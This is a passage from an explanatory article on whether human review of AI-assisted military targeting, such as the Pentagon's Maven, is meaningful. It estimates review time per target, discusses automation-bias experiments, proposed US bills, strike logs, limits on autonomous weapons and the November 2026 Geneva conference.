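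The Pentagon had already changed its doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing it. The version approved in April describes a future move from systems in which people initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't contain any.

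### Twenty-nine minutes per target

The number of people who reviewed the 1,000 or so targets of the first day in Iran isn't public, so the following illustration borrows a figure from an earlier US Army exercise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that in 2022 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. If 20 reviewers were on duty throughout the first day, their time would come to:

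```
20 reviewers × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 28,800 person-minutes
28,800 person-minutes / 1,000 targets = 28.8 person-minutes per target
```

The time actually available for review was probably different. The corps mostly directs artillery and missiles, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say air strikes are significantly more complex to plan. US Central Command may have had many more than 20 reviewers, and they started work before the first missile launch.

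War on the Rocks, an American site on defence policy, calculates a much smaller figure for the same 1,000 strikes, about 86 seconds per decision. That is 24 hours divided by 1,000, the time a single commander has for each strike when approving all of them one after another. The larger figure is also right, because it is based on 20 reviewers working on different targets at once.

In the next table, the minutes are rough guesses for a fixed site such as a depot or barracks.

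| Check | What the reviewers do | Person-minutes | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Find out when somebody last confirmed what the site is, and read any open notes | 5 | Yes |
| Independent check | Compare the record with a current satellite image, a map and public information | 12 | Yes, if a recent image exists |
| Track-record check | Look up the software's error rate for this type of target and terrain | 2 | Only if somebody measured it beforehand |
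| Reasoning check | Work out why the software proposed or ranked the target | Hours or more | No |

The first three checks take 19 minutes. The remaining 9.8 minutes have to cover the expected harm to civilians, the choice of weapon, the time of the attack and the legal advice. That is tight but not absurd, and far more than the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each name from Lavender. But a person is much harder to check than a depot. Confirming that a man belongs to an armed group can take weeks of surveillance, so the independent check wouldn't fit in the time available.

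If five specialists split the available time by reviewing each target in turn, each has less than six minutes, which is too short to do the independent check alone.

Some targets also need less time than others. If 900 of them take 15 minutes each, the 20 reviewers have 15,300 person-minutes left for the other 100, or about two and a half hours for each one. But somebody has to pick those 100, and War on the Rocks warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander ever sees. The Minab school might well have been given only 15 minutes, because everyone was confident that it was a naval facility. Confidence in a classification is therefore no reason to skip checking the date of the record or the new image.

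Planners can also hit fewer targets per day. In a sworn declaration quoted in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief mentioned 2,000 targets within 96 hours of the Iran war. If those targets had been spread evenly over the 96 hours, the same 20 reviewers would have had almost 58 minutes per target.

### Friend or foe on a screen

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the software. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people do this, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a human analyst, and varied how competent they said the adviser was.

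People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's general trust in AI also affected how much they relied on the advice.

If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on Maven could make a sceptical analyst too trusting. But the participants' experience was not assigned at random, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in education and probably in many other ways. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output, so the safe amount of training may be quite large.

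A newer experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group was less prone to automation bias and had more accurate expectations of AI. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on the bias in a military population. The result is encouraging for the Pentagon, but the academy trains future officers, and its students may not behave like tired officers weeks into a war. The paper also notes that flawed AI can cause harm through decisions high up in an organisation, even when the individual operator isn't biased. That fits the account of the officer who said the army had told him to treat Lavender's output as an order.

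Tasks on a screen leave out much of what could go wrong in a headquarters. The picture of an aircraft has a correct answer that the researchers know. No superior is demanding more targets, and a participant who hesitates doesn't endanger anyone. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly argues that tests of AI models reveal little about how people use a model under time pressure in a hierarchy, or whether their own skills fade over the years.

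It isn't clear whether the experiments overstate or understate how readily officers would trust an algorithm in a real strike. Horowitz and Kahn point to research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, so officers might be more careful with real bombs, but haste and fatigue could make them less careful. Most experiments also test people one at a time, whereas at Minab a whole chain of reviewers trusted one record. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests experiments with teams, which would be closer to those conditions.

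### Is approval control?

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took up this question in the US Congress on 16 September 2026, at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). One witness, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, spoke of an "approval button". *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) similarly argues that control can't depend only on who clicks last.

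An officer who has only 20 seconds, sees only the software's conclusion, or isn't allowed to refuse can stop a bad strike only by luck. Just Security asks how much time, information and independence reviewers need, and finds no answer in the six military AI bills that senators introduced in May and June. Armies could find out by experiment, for example by mixing 20 schools and clinics into a training list of 1,000 targets and counting how many the reviewers catch. A review that missed 19 of the 20 would offer little protection, even if many people signed it.

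Human Rights Watch goes further and wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Commanders would then no longer have to judge opaque recommendations, but people also choose wrong targets without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the bombings of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the Kunduz hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. The Minab error was in a database that people maintained by hand.

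#### Reasons or reliability

The philosopher Nathan Wood doubts that explanations would help a commander much. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, he argues that many autonomous military systems contain no AI, or AI simple enough to explain easily. He thinks explanations of opaque systems mainly help designers and troubleshooters, while people using the systems in the field need to know how they behave. An explanation could make these users careless, because a system that comes with explanations seems less likely to be wrong. Wood isn't against explainable AI, but he puts more weight on how well people and machines work together. Two papers from July 2026 that cite him, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* and *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, address the same problem. The second treats people as "handlers" of opaque systems. Similarly, a dog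 handler can't explain how the dog smells explosives but learns in training when to rely on it.

This is close to London's view of medical AI, and the heatmap experiments with clinicians support it. But a military track record goes out of date quickly. In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven correctly identified 60% of tanks, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A commander who knew only the 60% figure would have trusted Maven far too much in snow.

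Wood's argument is about explanations of the software, not evidence about the target. A commander can mostly manage without knowing why Maven ranked a building 40th, but needs the date of the image behind the record.

#### Oversight at the speed of the software

The article in War on the Rocks accepts that armies can't keep their present form of review at this speed, and proposes redesigning it with the help of AI. A second system would look for legal, ethical and strategic reasons to reject each recommended strike. It could also warn a commander that a lawful strike might wreck ceasefire talks. According to the article, in British practice a legal adviser assesses whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser assesses whether it should.

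This makes sense for routine comparisons, because software could check all 1,000 records against current maps much faster than 20 people could. But a second system that relies on the same old database will miss its errors, just as language models may share the mistakes of the model they rate. The article concedes that questioning the software can use up the time it saves. The strike also has to wait until somebody resolves any warning. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, although the officials who later spoke to Bloomberg described no such warning from Maven.

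#### The Pentagon's answer

The Pentagon says that people already make the decisions, as Admiral Cooper did about the war with Iran. Stanley (2026), the department's AI chief, told Congress in May that Maven's developers had built tools to "amplify human judgment", and that the software had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East. When Bloomberg asked about the April doctrine, an official said that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

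No public evidence contradicts this for the strikes in Iran, and the doctrine's more autonomous systems are not yet in use. But the witnesses in September didn't claim that strikes went ahead without human approval. To answer them, the Pentagon would have to say how long its reviewers had, what they saw and how many targets they rejected.

A House bill, H.R. 9729, would make one of the four checks law. For five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defence would be exempt. The proposal is sensible, but an outdated source might satisfy it. The old entry for the Minab school didn't use AI, and it would have confirmed the target. The law would work better if it also required the second source to be recent and separate from the first.

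### Before deployment, before launch and after the strike

Somebody else can do much of what a commander can't do in 29 minutes, either beforehand or afterwards. For example, a reasoning check that takes weeks is impossible on the first day of a war but possible a year earlier.

| When | Who | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Developers, testers and lawyers | Error rates, odd behaviour, conditions in which the software fails | Conditions nobody tested |
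| Before launch | Commander and staff | Old records, wrong locations, civilians nearby | Faults in the software that look plausible |
| After the strike | Investigators | What went wrong, and patterns over many strikes | Anything that nobody recorded |

Some of the Senate bills would set standards for the first stage. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that AI for using force makes no more errors than trained human operators, a standard that Maven's early tank recognition would have failed. Senator Adam Schiff's would require tests in realistic surroundings with civilians present. Such tests need a lot of cases. Suppose the army wants to be 95% sure that a detector confuses fewer than 1% of civilian lorries with military ones:

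```
chance of no mistakes in n tests at an error rate of 1% = 0.99^n

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37
0.99^299 ≈ 0.05
```

A detector that is wrong 1% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of passing 100 tests without a mistake. The army needs 299 tests in a row without a mistake, and another 299 in snow for the same assurance there. A commander can't produce these figures during a war, but can demand to see them and refuse to use the software if they are missing.

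#### Logs

Investigators can learn from a strike only what somebody kept. The US review of the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, as War on the Rocks recalls, could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. When people asked about civilian deaths from reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it couldn't determine whether AI had played a part, writes Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. No advance in explainable AI would help with that. The department would have needed a log, such as this invented one:

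```
02:14:05   software version 5.2 ranks target 417 as number 212
02:14:05   record on screen: "storage depot", last confirmed 2019
02:31:40   analyst opens file
02:32:25   analyst approves; newest image not opened
02:40:10   lawyer opens file
02:41:00   lawyer approves
```

These six lines show that the analyst took 45 seconds, the lawyer took 50 and the analyst never opened the newest image. They don't show why the software ranked the target 212th. To find out, investigators would need the saved version of the software and all its inputs, so they could change one input and run the software again. If a language model wrote a summary of the target, the log should contain that summary, since the model might write something different the next time.

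A log can also show that a file stayed open for ten minutes, but that doesn't prove anyone read it. The armed force controls its own logs, and outsiders may have to wait a long time to see them, as the unpublished Minab investigation suggests. At the September hearing, Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston discussed auditing strikes afterward. An armed force that did these audits regularly, and recorded whether each target was what its staff had thought, would also build the track record that commanders now lack.

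### Area, duration and type of target

SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that both decision support and autonomous weapons affect people's role in targeting. With Maven, someone can still look at the particular building before the missile is launched. But a person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The commander has to judge in advance everything the weapon might find, and can make that easier by limiting the area it searches, how long it searches and the types of object it may attack.

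To see the effect of such limits, suppose that drones search a road for military lorries, and tests suggest that the software mistakes 2% of civilian lorries for military ones.

```
expected mistakes = civilian lorries per hour × hours × error rate

busy road, one hour:       30 × 1   × 0.02 = 0.6
busy road, ten minutes:    30 × 1/6 × 0.02 = 0.1
quiet road, ten minutes:    2 × 1/6 × 0.02 ≈ 0.007
```

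Choosing a quieter road and a shorter search makes a mistake about 90 times less likely, without anyone having to understand how the detector works. Restricting the drones to tanks might also reduce the 2% error rate, because few civilian vehicles resemble a tank. The commander can check the traffic with a reconnaissance drone but has to rely on the testers for the error rate. If refugees start using the quiet road, the calculation will be wrong, so the weapon also needs a way to call off the attack.

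Armies have used such limits for decades. Air defence systems such as Patriot can fire by themselves at incoming missiles and aircraft, within settings that people choose beforehand. Even so, in March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members, after the system classified the plane as an enemy missile. The British investigation, cited by Horowitz and Kahn, found that the battery's crew had only about a minute to overrule the system and that its criteria for recognising missiles were too broad. Limits also can't correct a decision to attack the wrong kind of place, as when a Molniya with a small search area, a petrol station, killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

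#### The Geneva conference

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants international law to impose limits of this kind, with a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty covering weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding.

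The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the states told the expert group to develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

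About 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections alone forced several meetings to be cancelled during the week.

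Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the countries that object, as states did with landmines in the 1990s. They would get stricter rules sooner, but the rules wouldn't bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. Since neither kind of treaty would cover decision support, a commander reviewing a target list from Maven would still have only the general duty to do everything feasible to verify the targets.
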